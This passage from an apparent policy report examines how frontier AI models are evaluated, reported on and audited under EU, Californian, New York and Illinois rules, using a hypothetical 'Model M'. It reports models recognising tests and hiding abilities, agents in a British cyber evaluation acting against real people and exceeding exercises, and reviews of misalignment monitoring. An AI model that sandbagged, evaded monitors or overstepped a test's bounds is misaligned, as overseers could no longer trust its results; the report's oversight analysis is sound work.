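Some international cooperation now produces findings about particular models. In July 2026 the British and American institutes published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) includes results from ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a known vulnerability into a complete working attack. The chart of these results shows a 95 percent confidence interval for each model, so readers can see which differences between models might be due to chance.

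To address the problem that the first exercise exposed, the Network's later guidance distinguishes consistent scoring from consistent instructions. Evaluators should always score answers in the same way, but they need not always give every model the same instructions, because instructions that suit one model may be poor for another. If each laboratory finds the best instructions for its own model, however, the score partly measures the laboratory's skill. Anyone comparing two models' greatest abilities has to accept this, but should at least check that both teams had similar time and budgets.

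### How much elicitation is enough

A model's score often keeps rising as testers put in more effort. The Network's document cites British research in which success rates on cyber tasks rose with larger computing budgets. Testers who stop after 20 attempts may therefore report lower ability than those who stop after 200, and neither number is a natural stopping point.

The Code requires testers to match the capabilities of the misuse actors in the scenario. This works fairly well for five criminals with $5,000, who could afford 500 attempts at $10 each. A company with $2 billion in revenue can easily run more than that. It works less well for a state agency that might spend months and millions of dollars, or for attackers who share tricks online after the release. The Code also requires "state-of-the-art" methods, which keeps developers from using old ones but leaves the developer and the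 regulator to argue over what the state of the art was on the day of the test.

Published reports make this hard to settle. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared eight developers' descriptions of their elicitation with Appendix 3. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it noted flexible limits on how much text the model could generate in cyber tests, and results over five attempts in some weapons-related tests. These details are useful, but they don't show what a tenfold larger budget would have done. A developer could show this by reporting the model's score at several budgets. If Model M's score went from 50 to 60 to 61 percent as the budget grew, readers could reasonably believe that the testers had found most of its ability. If the score was still climbing steeply at the largest budget, they would know that the test had stopped too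 early.

### Recognised tests and leaked questions

A model that recognises a test may behave differently than it does with customers, for example by refusing more requests or hiding an ability. Testers can search its written reasoning for remarks like "this looks like an evaluation", and the Network's document asks them to report any they find. But a model can recognise a test without saying so in its reasoning, and measuring this unstated recognition remains an open research problem. The Code lists a model's ability to tell when it is being evaluated among the capabilities that can create systemic risk.

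More realistic tests help, though a model can easily recognise a practice network with no employees and no old emails as a test. Fine-tuning can help reveal hidden abilities. If a little extra training on similar exercises raises Model M's score from 20 to 60 percent, the model may have been holding back, or it may only have learned the format. Either way, the testers know that it can reach 60 percent with little extra training.

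When questions from a test for dangerous abilities leak, the results usually err on the side of caution, because a model that remembers the answers looks more dangerous than it is. Testers worry more about underestimating the danger. A developer that knows the questions could train the model to refuse exactly those, which would lower the model's score without changing its ability.

Keeping test questions secret is the obvious remedy. In July 2026 NIST launched a programme that tests models on data they have not seen, starting with models that handle both images and text, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. But outsiders cannot check secret questions for mistakes. Canada's institute has argued for publishing as much as possible about an evaluation's purpose and method while withholding sensitive material, such as questions about weapons.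 Testers could also publish a few sample questions and retire them from the test.

### Testing agents

Agents are harder to test than chatbots because each run can take a different path, and an early mistake may spoil every later step. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes the researchers' tests of 14 models, in which reliability improved only slightly as the models became more capable. An agent that solves 60 percent of exercises on average may solve a particular exercise on one run and fail it on the next. This inconsistency is a problem for customers who need dependable work, but it is less of an obstacle to criminals, who may need only one success.

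A realistic test can also harm people outside it. In August 2026 Britain's institute reported that agents in one of its cyber evaluations had taken sustained action against real people. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the testers had given the agents internet access so that they would have the same tools as a real attacker. The institute paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened its controls on internet access, introduced live monitoring and reconsidered its test design. By October 1 it could resume most of its work.

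The incident exposes a conflict in the guidance. The Code requires signatories to match the abilities of likely attackers, who have internet access. The Network's document recommends turning off internet access where it isn't essential, partly to stop models from looking up answers. A simulated internet would partly satisfy both aims, but it is expensive to build and a capable model may recognise it.

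*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), from NIST and the American security agencies NSA and CISA, offers ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. They include monitoring for unexpected activity, being able to shut it down, and checking the containment before restarting. The practices make a test safer to run but don't help interpret the score. The Network plans to focus particularly on agents in its next guidance.

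### Testing before internal use

Developers usually use a new model themselves before they sell it. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues) notes that Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with advanced cyberattack abilities, was available inside the company for at least six weeks before Anthropic announced it. If the developer's staff let Model M write code and run experiments during such a period, a test just before the public release would come too late for some of the risks.

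The Code only partly addresses this. Signatories run lighter tests throughout development, at trigger points they choose, such as a certain amount of training compute. These tests need not meet the requirements of Appendix 3. The full assessment must take place before the model reaches the market at the latest, so a developer can follow the Code and still use a powerful model internally for weeks after only a quick automated check.

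In October, UK AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) argued that rapid progress has outpaced several practices for managing risk, especially now that risks emerge "earlier, during AI development itself". The institute wants to work with developers on the technical practices and controls it considers most urgent, and hopes this could later inform formal standards. It isn't asking for mandatory requirements. The paper follows the British prime minister's commitment at the United Nations in September to work towards principles and standards for the secure development of the most capable systems.

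OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, proposes a stronger requirement for one stage of training. Developers would have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power, although OpenAI acknowledges that AI developers can't yet make theirs as rigorous.

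*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, November 2026) proposes a simpler method, a fixed waiting period. A developer would send an auditor a hash identifying the exact parameters of each saved version of a model, then use that version only for safety tests for 10 days at first, a period that might later rise to 90. The developer could keep training the model in the meantime, because a rule that also stopped training would encourage developers to submit fewer versions.

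With a 10-day wait, Model M's engineers would always be working with a version at least 10 days old. That seems a minor handicap, but a 90-day wait would be a serious one against competitors in countries without the rule. A developer could also run only weak tests during the wait, so the proposal still needs some agreement on what good testing involves.

### Whether it is too early for standards

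Some of these problems support the view that the science is too young to standardise. A benchmark can become saturated within months, whereas Part 8 of ISO/IEC 42119 has been in progress since 2025 and is still a draft. If a committee had fixed a set of exercises two years ago, developers might now be running an easy test because a standard required it. The public might also trust a certificate that showed only that someone had run the wrong test correctly. When NIST released AI 800-2, it wrote that consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluations "are only beginning to emerge".

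A committee can agree on testing methods before it agrees on pass marks. Testers of any model should hold back some tasks for the final score, report a margin of error, record the settings and keep the transcripts. These practices don't depend on which benchmark they use or on how much ability counts as dangerous. Medical researchers likewise agreed to use control groups and register trial plans in advance without agreeing on how well every drug must work. The Network's document also describes registering an evaluation's plan in advance as best practice.

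The reply is convincing for that kind of rule, and drafters have followed it in practice. NIST has covered benchmarks, statistics and uplift in separate documents, and NIST (2026) took comments until October 6 on a broader testing framework, AI 200-2. Singapore's proposal for Part 8 stressed reproducible and comparable results, according to MLex's *Singapore proposes global standard for generative-AI testing* (2026).

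The argument is less convincing for elicitation, where the method itself is unsettled. A standard could require testers to report their budget and show how the score changed as it grew, but nobody can yet specify a budget that would be enough for every model. Standard methods would also leave Model M's developer free to choose its own 70 percent threshold. But if every developer tested in the same way, a regulator could see that Model M scored 66 percent while its competitors scored 40 percent, and ask why its developer considered that acceptable. Without common methods, the developer could always reply that the other laboratories had used different settings.

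## Publishing safety plans and test results

A regulator can compare Model M's 66 percent with a competitor's 40 percent only if both developers publish their results and explain how they got them. Frontier developers produce two main documents. The safety framework is a plan for all the company's models. It covers which severe risks the company tests for, which results would make it add protections, and who decides. The system card comes out with a particular model and reports its test results and safeguards. The EU's Code of Practice calls its version of the system card a Model Report, and California and New York call theirs a transparency report.

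The plan is useful mainly because the developer writes it before seeing the test results. If Model M's developer has written that a score of 70 percent on its cyberattack exercises calls for stronger protections, readers can compare the score in the system card with that threshold. Otherwise the developer could decide what counted as too high after seeing the score.

### What a safety framework has to cover

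Companies wrote these plans before any law required them. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, introduced the idea in 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish a safety plan, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve published plans by December 2025.

METR checked the twelve plans for nine elements. All twelve described safeguards for released models, some form of accountability and a way of updating the plan. Nine set capability thresholds, and eight gave conditions for halting development. Only seven stated an intention to draw out a model's full ability in tests. This is a serious gap, because a threshold is of little use if poor testing can make a model appear to fall below it.

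The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, the part of SB 53 on publication, lists ten topics that a large developer's framework must address. Besides standards, thresholds and safeguards, they include the security of unreleased models, the use of outside assessors, and risks from the developer's internal use of its models, such as a model getting around oversight. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* lists the same ten topics but requires more detail.

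The EU Code is more specific. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires signatories to justify their risk tiers and describe the protections each tier would need. They must also estimate when they will have a model above the highest tier their models have already reached, and state whether outsiders, including governments, have a say in decisions to go ahead. The estimates may be ranges or probabilities, but signatories must give reasons for them. A developer that expects to reach a dangerous tier within a year would therefore have to tell the AI Office.

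| | Contents of the plan | Who sees it | When it is due | What the developer may leave out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Test triggers, risk tiers, safeguards, forecasts, responsibilities | The AI Office sees all of it; the public gets a summary where this helps to assess or limit risks | Within four weeks of notifying the Commission, and two weeks before release | From the summary only: details that would weaken safeguards, and sensitive commercial information |
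| California's SB 53 | Ten topics | Everyone | Since January 2026, with a yearly review; changes within 30 days | Whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to obey another law |
| New York's RAISE Act | The same ten topics, "in detail" | Everyone | From January 1, 2027, with the same review and 30-day rule | As in California |
| Hiroshima framework | No separate plan; a questionnaire covers risk management | Everyone | Every 12 months | No redaction rule; the company decides how much to write |

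The EU deadlines can fall before a model has finished training. Suppose Model M's developer approved its training plan on March 1 and began its 69-day training run the same day. It would have to notify the Commission by March 15 and, if it had no framework yet, finalize one by April 12. Training would end around May 9, so the developer would have set its risk tiers almost a month before it had a finished model to test, which makes it harder to fit the tiers to the results.

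A company can use one document for several laws. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, for example, is both its official framework under SB 53 and its public summary for the EU Code. OpenAI keeps its older Preparedness Framework as a separate document, partly for practices that go beyond what the law requires. In *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, the law firm Morrison Foerster advises developers to check whether their existing frameworks will meet New York's requirements.

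California can fine a developer for breaking its own official framework, but that power probably doesn't cover promises that OpenAI makes only in the Preparedness Framework. The state's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk might still apply to them. Anyone who wants to know what a company has bound itself to do therefore has to check which document contains the promise.

### How much risk is acceptable

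An organisation that follows ISO 31000, the general standard on risk management, decides early how it will measure the likelihood and consequences of harm and judge whether a risk is acceptable. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compared that approach with the safety frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The study, led from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, also drew on ISO/IEC 23894, which applies ISO 31000 to AI, and on a standard for medical devices.

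The companies' thresholds mostly described what a model could do, such as help someone with basic training make a known biological weapon. The companies seldom explained how likely harm would be once a model reached a threshold, or why they had set the threshold there. Anthropic gave one of the clearest reasons, saying it had loosely modelled its levels on the US government's rules for handling dangerous pathogens. Readers also couldn't tell whether a company's top tier for biology was as dangerous as its top tier for automated AI research.

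Aviation regulators, for example, have a stated level of acceptable risk of less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Ziosi and colleagues convert this to about one failure in 114,155 years of continuous flying by a single aircraft.

Model M's developer could attempt something similar for its cyberattack threshold. Suppose that 1,000 small criminal groups a year try to break into mid-sized companies and that 2 percent succeed without the model. If a model that solved 70 percent of the exercises raised the success rate to 5 percent, there would be 30 more break-ins a year, costing $120 million at $4 million each. If the developer's safeguards prevented nine in ten of these, the remaining damage would be $12 million a year. The framework could then state the most annual damage the company would accept.

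All of these inputs are invented, and a real developer's would be rough guesses too. Aircraft makers have decades of accident records, but nobody has good data on how much a model helps criminals. A precise-looking number could make a weak guess seem scientific. A company's critic might still want the guess published, because someone who knows about burglary insurance or network security could then point out which input is wrong. They couldn't do that if the company published only a threshold of 70 percent, without its reasons.

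The five frameworks had other gaps. Most began with a fixed list of risks and included little on how the company would find new ones. Several relied on more than one kind of evidence without explaining how they would combine it. Few covered whether the people responsible for safety would have enough staff and money, which the ISO standards treat as basic.

In some respects the frameworks were ahead of the standards. Some companies used quick tests to decide when a model needed deeper examination, and some tested models with the tools that customers would probably add. Ziosi and colleagues found these practices rare or absent in the general standards, and recommended combining the approaches of the frameworks and the standards.

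OpenAI's newer framework closes part of the gap. The company estimates both the severity and the probability of harm from weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. It counts a risk as severe if a model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in one incident, the same figures as in the American laws. But those figures define only severity. The passage on accepting risk refers to "acceptable levels" without giving a probability, and OpenAI relies partly on a "holistic judgment" to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, so a reader can see how the company approaches the decision but can't predict it.

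### What the law requires with each model

The report on a particular model is due around the time of its release.

| | Contents of the report | Who sees it | When it is due |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Reasons for release, test methods and results, sample outputs, safeguards, outside evaluators' reports | The AI Office sees all of it; the public gets a summary where this helps to assess or limit risks | By release, or up to 15 business days later if the developer acts in good faith and sends an interim report |
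| California and New York | Basic facts about the model; from large developers, also summaries of risk assessments, their results and outside evaluators' involvement | Everyone | By release, and again for substantially modified versions |
| Hiroshima framework | No report on a single model; the company describes its testing and publishing in general | Everyone | Every 12 months |

The rules on what a developer may leave out are the same as for the plan.

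The law firm BCLP, in *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, describes the Model Report as a document for the AI Office. It contains much more than the public will normally see. For each relevant test, signatories give the office at least five randomly chosen examples of the model's inputs and outputs, and more on request. Random selection is useful because a developer might otherwise choose flattering examples. The public summary needs only a high-level description of the results and safeguards, and no summary is required for a model that is no riskier than one already judged safe.

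In California and New York, the authorities get the same report as the public, and a developer can include it in its system card. The basic facts are the company's website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages and types of output, the intended uses and any general restrictions. A start-up with little revenue that trained a copy of Model M would have to publish only these facts and would not have to disclose whether the model could help with a cyberattack.

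Internal use doesn't trigger a public report in either state, because a developer "deploys" a model only when it makes it available to others. If Model M's developer used the model in-house for six months, it would send summaries of any assessments of the resulting catastrophic risks to the state, normally every three months. The developer can set another reasonable schedule in California by telling the Office of Emergency Services, but in New York the state's new AI office has to agree to it. New York also exempts the summaries from its public records law, so the public may learn about the risks only when the model goes on sale, or not at all.

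### The Hiroshima questionnaire

The G7 countries agreed on a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers in 2023, through the Hiroshima AI Process. The OECD runs the code's reporting system. The first round of reporting began in February 2025 and produced 25 reports, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*.

The original questionnaire, the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, had seven sections, whose topics included risk evaluation, security, labelling AI-generated content and supporting digital literacy. Companies had to describe how they tested systems before moving them beyond development and which evaluation results they published, but they did not have to include the results.

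OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) describes the company's red-teaming processes as "rigorous" and gives the example of more than 100 outside testers, speaking 45 languages between them, who tried to make GPT-4o misbehave before its launch. The report doesn't include how often the testers succeeded, but links to the model's system card for that information.

The OECD launched a simpler second version in May 2026, with separate questions for companies that develop models, build applications or use them. According to the OECD (2026), more than 50 organisations promised to report. They include Amazon, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, as well as Paris's public transport operator and a preparatory school. This is a good sign for participation, but a form that suits a school can't cover tests for weapons risks in much depth.

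The OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* says that OECD staff check whether an organisation is eligible, has answered every question and has provided working links. They don't verify the substance of the answers. An organisation can lose its place on the public list if its information is inaccurate or it acts against what it reported, but since the staff don't routinely check for either, somebody else would have to notice. The main benefit is that a company's general practices are described in one public place, where a journalist can compare them with what the company later does.

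### A common vocabulary

These documents are hard to compare partly because companies organise them differently. ISO/IEC 12792, a transparency taxonomy published in 2025, lists the kinds of information people may need about an AI system and sorts them into four levels: the context in which an organisation uses the system, the system as a whole, the models inside it, and the datasets.

A hospital that wanted to buy a diagnosis tool built on Model M could use the list to prepare its questions. The toolmaker would answer questions about the system and how the hospital would use it, and Model M's developer would answer questions about the model and its training data. The developer would struggle to answer the context-level questions alone, because it doesn't know everywhere customers will use the model.

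The taxonomy is less suited to describing a frontier model's dangerous abilities. It identifies what kind of information to report but not how much is enough, so one developer could fill in the evaluation entry with a single sentence and another with forty pages. The taxonomy would help a regulator find the test results in each company's report, but to judge them, the regulator also needs a list of what a test result should contain.

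### Making a test result checkable

STREAM, a reporting standard that researchers proposed in August 2025 after consulting 23 experts, lists what developers should report about chemical and biological tests and includes a three-page template. A developer that follows it explains which threat a test relates to, how the testers built and marked the test, how hard they tried to draw out the model's abilities, how the model did compared with people, and what the developer concluded from the results. Most of this applies equally well to cyberattack tests.

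A system card for Model M might contain this sentence:

> Model M underwent extensive cybersecurity testing with leading experts, and we found no significant increase in risk.

No reader could show that this was wrong. "Extensive" could mean a weekend, and "significant" has no stated limit. A version in the spirit of STREAM would be longer:

> From June 1 to June 26 we gave the release version of Model M, with its refusal training removed, 200 network-intrusion exercises that we had not used for tuning. The model had a command line, no internet access, and one attempt at each exercise with up to $10 of computing. It solved 132 (66 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 59 to 73). Twelve security professionals with a day per exercise solved 40 percent. Our framework's next cyber tier begins at 70 percent. We cannot rule out that the model has reached it, so we are applying that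 tier's safeguards.

The numbers change the meaning as well as adding detail. The model did much better than the professionals, and its developer can't rule out that it belongs in a more dangerous tier. Both facts are hard to reconcile with "no significant increase in risk".

The longer version also makes the test's weaknesses easier to see. A security researcher might object that real criminals would make more than one attempt, or that $10 of computing is too little for a hard exercise. Another might ask who the twelve professionals were and whether they had worked on this kind of network. The developer could respond by adding a chart of scores at higher budgets and one or two sample exercises. Readers would then know exactly what the developer was claiming, though they would still have to trust that it had reported the test truthfully.

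### How much companies publish

Researchers at Stanford and other universities compile the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which measures disclosure across the industry. They score each company on 100 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether it discloses its training compute or explains how it tests for risks, and give one point for each indicator it satisfies.

The average score was 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in the December 2025 edition, which covered 13 companies. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14. Companies were most secretive about training data, training compute and how people used their models after release.

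Part of the fall may come from changes in measurement. In 2025 the researchers replaced many indicators with more demanding ones and added previously unscored companies, so the 2024 and 2025 averages aren't fully comparable. The gap between 95 and 14 is stronger evidence because both scores come from the same edition. It suggests that much of the secrecy is a choice, although IBM, which sells mainly to businesses, has commercial reasons to document its models that a consumer chatbot company may lack. The score also measures only disclosure, so a company could earn points for reporting that it did almost no safety testing.

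That edition came out just before SB 53 took effect, so it can't show whether the law has made developers more open. In their Carnegie study of the law's first year, Singer and colleagues say it is meant to produce evidence for later policy. Legislators risk locking in bad rules if they act too early and leaving the public exposed if they wait. SB 53 therefore lets companies design their own safety practices, requires them to disclose the evidence, and gives public bodies a role in checking it.

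On that view, a weak framework in 2026 is not yet a failure of the law, provided that somebody reads it and the next one is better. The study treats the amount of detail in frameworks as one of the choices that California makes early and then lives with for years. It also concludes that the state needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation, and the "verify" half of the approach does depend on people who can tell a good test from a poor one. (One of the study's writers has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the developers' summaries, and another has joined Anthropic.)

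### Attackers, vague promises and moving thresholds

Publishing test results can help attackers. If Model M's system card included the three harmful requests that got past its safeguards, attackers would copy them within hours. The developer can leave those requests out and still report that the model refused 297 of 300. Most of the details needed to check a result, such as the number of exercises, the budget and the comparison with professionals, are of little use to criminals, who can find out what a public model does by trying it.

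The harder problem is that the developer decides what is too dangerous to publish. California and New York require the developer to describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and to keep the full text for five years. Neither state automatically receives the full text, so an excessive redaction might go unnoticed unless the state's Attorney General investigated. The EU handles this better because its AI Office receives the full document and can compare it with the public summary.

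Developers also have an incentive to write vague promises. SB 53 and the RAISE Act reduce it a little by excusing statements about catastrophic risk, or about following the framework, that the developer made in good faith and that were reasonable at the time. A developer that reported 66 percent after a careful test would be excused if somebody later found a bug and the true figure was 71. But the laws don't excuse a failure to do what the framework promised, so precise promises still carry some risk.

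New York's "in detail" requirement is the more direct remedy, and the state is preparing to enforce it. On November 17, its Attorney General announced an AI enforcement unit, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). A large developer that publishes an inadequate framework risks a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Nobody knows yet how much detail a court would require. A regulator could make disputes over this easier to settle by publishing a form with fields for the threshold, the test and the safeguards, since it is much easier to prove that a field is empty than that a paragraph lacks sufficient detail.

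Developers can also change their own thresholds. All twelve plans that METR examined provided for updates, which are necessary because tests become too easy and companies discover new risks. Updates become a problem when a company changes a threshold just as a model is about to reach it. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also allowed the company to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

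Suppose Model M scores 66 percent, and its developer raises the threshold from 70 to 80 percent in response. Under SB 53, the developer could release the model the same day under the new threshold and publish the change, with its reasons, up to 30 days later. It would have to summarise the results in the system card at release, but readers might have only the old framework to compare them with. In the EU, the developer would have to log the change with a date, a version number and an explanation, and send the new framework to the AI Office within five business days of confirming it.

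A log makes the change visible but doesn't prevent it. A stricter rule would apply a new, looser threshold only to models whose testing began after the company had published it. Another option is to require the system card to report the result against both the old and the new threshold for a year. Model M's developer could then still argue that 80 percent was the better threshold, but its system card would also show that the result called for stronger safeguards under the old one.

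## Outside evaluation and audits

Readers of a system card rely on the developer's word, however detailed the card is. If Model M's developer reports that the model solved 132 of 200 network-intrusion exercises, a reader can question the method but can't tell whether the number is true. Some outsiders can check more than readers can. A government institute can test the model, usually for dangers to national security. A private evaluator can also test it, and may review the developer's argument that the risks are acceptable. An auditor checks whether the company's practices and claims meet stated criteria, such as a law or the company's own safety framework.

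| | Government institute | Private evaluator | Auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical access | The model, often with fewer safeguards | The model, often with fewer safeguards; sometimes internal records and staff | Internal records, unredacted documents and staff |
| Typical time | Days to weeks for each model | Weeks to months | Months, often repeated every year |
| Who pays | Taxpayers | Donors or the developer | Usually the developer |

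The access an outside evaluator needs depends on what is being checked. Evaluators can test the ordinary product to see what customers will get, or a version without safeguards to see what a criminal could get by finding a way around them. Neither test shows whether the developer followed its own release procedure. To check that, an auditor needs to read the records of the release decision and be able to ask staff about anything missing from them.

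The roles of evaluator and auditor overlap in practice. METR is a private evaluator, but for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), staff read internal documents and interviewed Anthropic employees, much as an auditor would.

### Government testing

On May 5, 2026, the US centre, then called CAISI, signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*, the centre can test their models before and after release, and the companies may supply versions with reduced safeguards or none. Experts from other agencies can take part, and some testing can take place in classified settings. By then the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models.

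Few private evaluators can offer classified testing. A government weapons scientist can judge whether a model's answer about a nuclear device is dangerous without telling the developer which part of it was right. But the testing agreements are voluntary, and so are any improvements developers make afterwards.

The public may also learn very little. CBS News reported in September that the White House still had not released the voluntary testing framework it finalised in August (*White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). If the centre tested Model M under rules like these, customers might learn that it was tested but not how it performed.

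The EU's AI Office has stronger powers. Since August 2 it has been able to demand documents, request access to a model and run its own evaluations, and it can fine a company that refuses. But the unit that does this work has 36 people (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Tens of models are expected to pass the EU's compute threshold, so the unit will probably have to examine a few closely and rely on developers' documents for the rest.

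Giving outside testers a model without safeguards creates its own risk. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in the British tests that reached real people in the summer, Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs. The model was running without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic applies to its general releases. Outside testers therefore need containment at least as good as the developer's.

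### The Code's rules on external evaluators

Companies that signed the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice must have qualified, independent outside evaluators test a model with systemic risk, as well as testing it themselves. They must give these evaluators enough access, information and time.

A company can skip outside testing if its model is no riskier than one already judged safe, or if it looked early for qualified evaluators, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and found none. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable, and explain to the AI Office why it had no outside evaluators.

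The exception for a failed search makes sense while evaluators are scarce, but developers could abuse it. Model M's developer could offer so little time, or demand such strict control over publication, that every competent evaluator declined. The AI Office would have to check the terms offered as well as the length of the search.

After a model's release, signatories to the Code also give some outside researchers free access to the model, with minimal safeguards where appropriate, and promise not to retaliate against them for publishing what they find in good faith.

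### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic publishes long arguments about how dangerous its models are, and METR has reviewed several of these arguments. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has a chapter on misalignment, which is when a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. The company argued that its models were unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that their known misalignment would do little harm, and that they were very unlikely to have severe undetected misalignment. It also argued that its monitoring and other controls would probably limit much of the remaining danger.

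On October 20, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's verdict in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

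The conclusion is reassuring about the models Anthropic had in July, but it will not apply to a much more capable one. The review was also fairly light, since METR worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part. It did neither, but when companies have that right, the public can't know how many unfavourable reviews were never published.

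An earlier review had a similar result. In May, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development. But METR relied on other evidence, including its own tests, and wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's report. It also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no", the sort of small mistake that customers reading a system card would hardly ever catch.

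METR's access has since grown. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the team had six people, working in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. The first results came on November 5 in METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR again agreed that the risk had been low, but thought it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

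Other companies have allowed shorter inspections. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a one-month pilot for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) on the risks from AI agents working inside the companies.

### Audits in Illinois and Washington

Illinois is the first American state to require audits. Its SB 315 requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year, starting on January 1, 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify, whichever is later. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards and have technical expertise in frontier model safety. The law also regulates conflicts of interest and publication of the report, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Wilson Sonsini notes that developers must give the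 auditor everything it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of published documents. California and New York do not give outside auditors that right.

The law, as quoted by DLA Piper (2026), requires an audit only of compliance with its section on safety frameworks. The auditor describes how far the developer complied and makes recommendations. Suppose the developer of Model M commits in its framework to run 200 cyberattack exercises before each release and to strengthen safeguards if the model scores 70 percent or higher. An auditor could discover that the developer skipped the exercises for one version, but the audit would not establish that 70 percent was a sensible threshold or that Model M was safe.

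A vague framework would also make the audit easier to pass. Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, has criticised Anthropic for writing a separate compliance framework that he considers weaker than its main safety policy and that has no binding provisions on internal use. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reports that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the separate framework as necessary for flexibility. If auditors have to use that framework, outsiders would learn little from a clean audit about how Anthropic uses its models internally.

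Voluntary audits should start sooner. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026, and aim to have a board committee review compliance by the end of January. The auditors have no deadline for finishing, so the public may know who they are for some time without knowing what they found.

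### What an audit could show about Model M

An auditor who spends three weeks with a model and one who spends three years inside the company may both report finding no serious problem. *Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 proposal by Miles Brundage and many co-authors, introduced four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers can tell such reports apart. The table applies these levels to Model M.

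| Level | Access and time | Rough cost | What a reader could conclude | What the auditor could miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Several versions through an online interface, and some documents, for weeks or a few months | $300,000 to $600,000 | Standard tests found no sign that Model M can reliably carry out a new kind of cyberattack | Abilities that take more skill to draw out; practices that differ from the documents |
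| AAL-2, moderate | Some of the model's internals, test logs, decision records and staff interviews, for at least several months | $1 million or more | The score of 66 percent is genuine and the developer followed its release procedure | Problems outside the sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | All models, systems and relevant staff, for several years | Several million dollars a year | The developer has no large undisclosed training run | Tampering with the monitoring itself; compromised chips |
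| AAL-4, very high | Tamper-evident logs, checks on the chips and unannounced inspections, continuously | Several million dollars a year | The developer is keeping to an agreed limit, even if it has tried to cheat | Entirely new ways of cheating |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They describe the costs as very uncertain. But Model M's developer could easily afford $1 million, so price alone is a poor reason to refuse an audit.

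The step from AAL-1 to AAL-2 matters most for Model M's test score. Suppose the developer had wrongly marked 12 of the 132 successful exercises as failures and reported a score of 60 percent. The uncertainty range would then be 53 to 67 percent, entirely below the 70 percent threshold, and the developer could avoid the stronger safeguards. An AAL-1 auditor would mostly rely on the developer's internal results, but an AAL-2 auditor could re-mark 50 of the 200 transcripts, chosen at random, and would have about a 97 percent chance of including at least one of the 12 errors.

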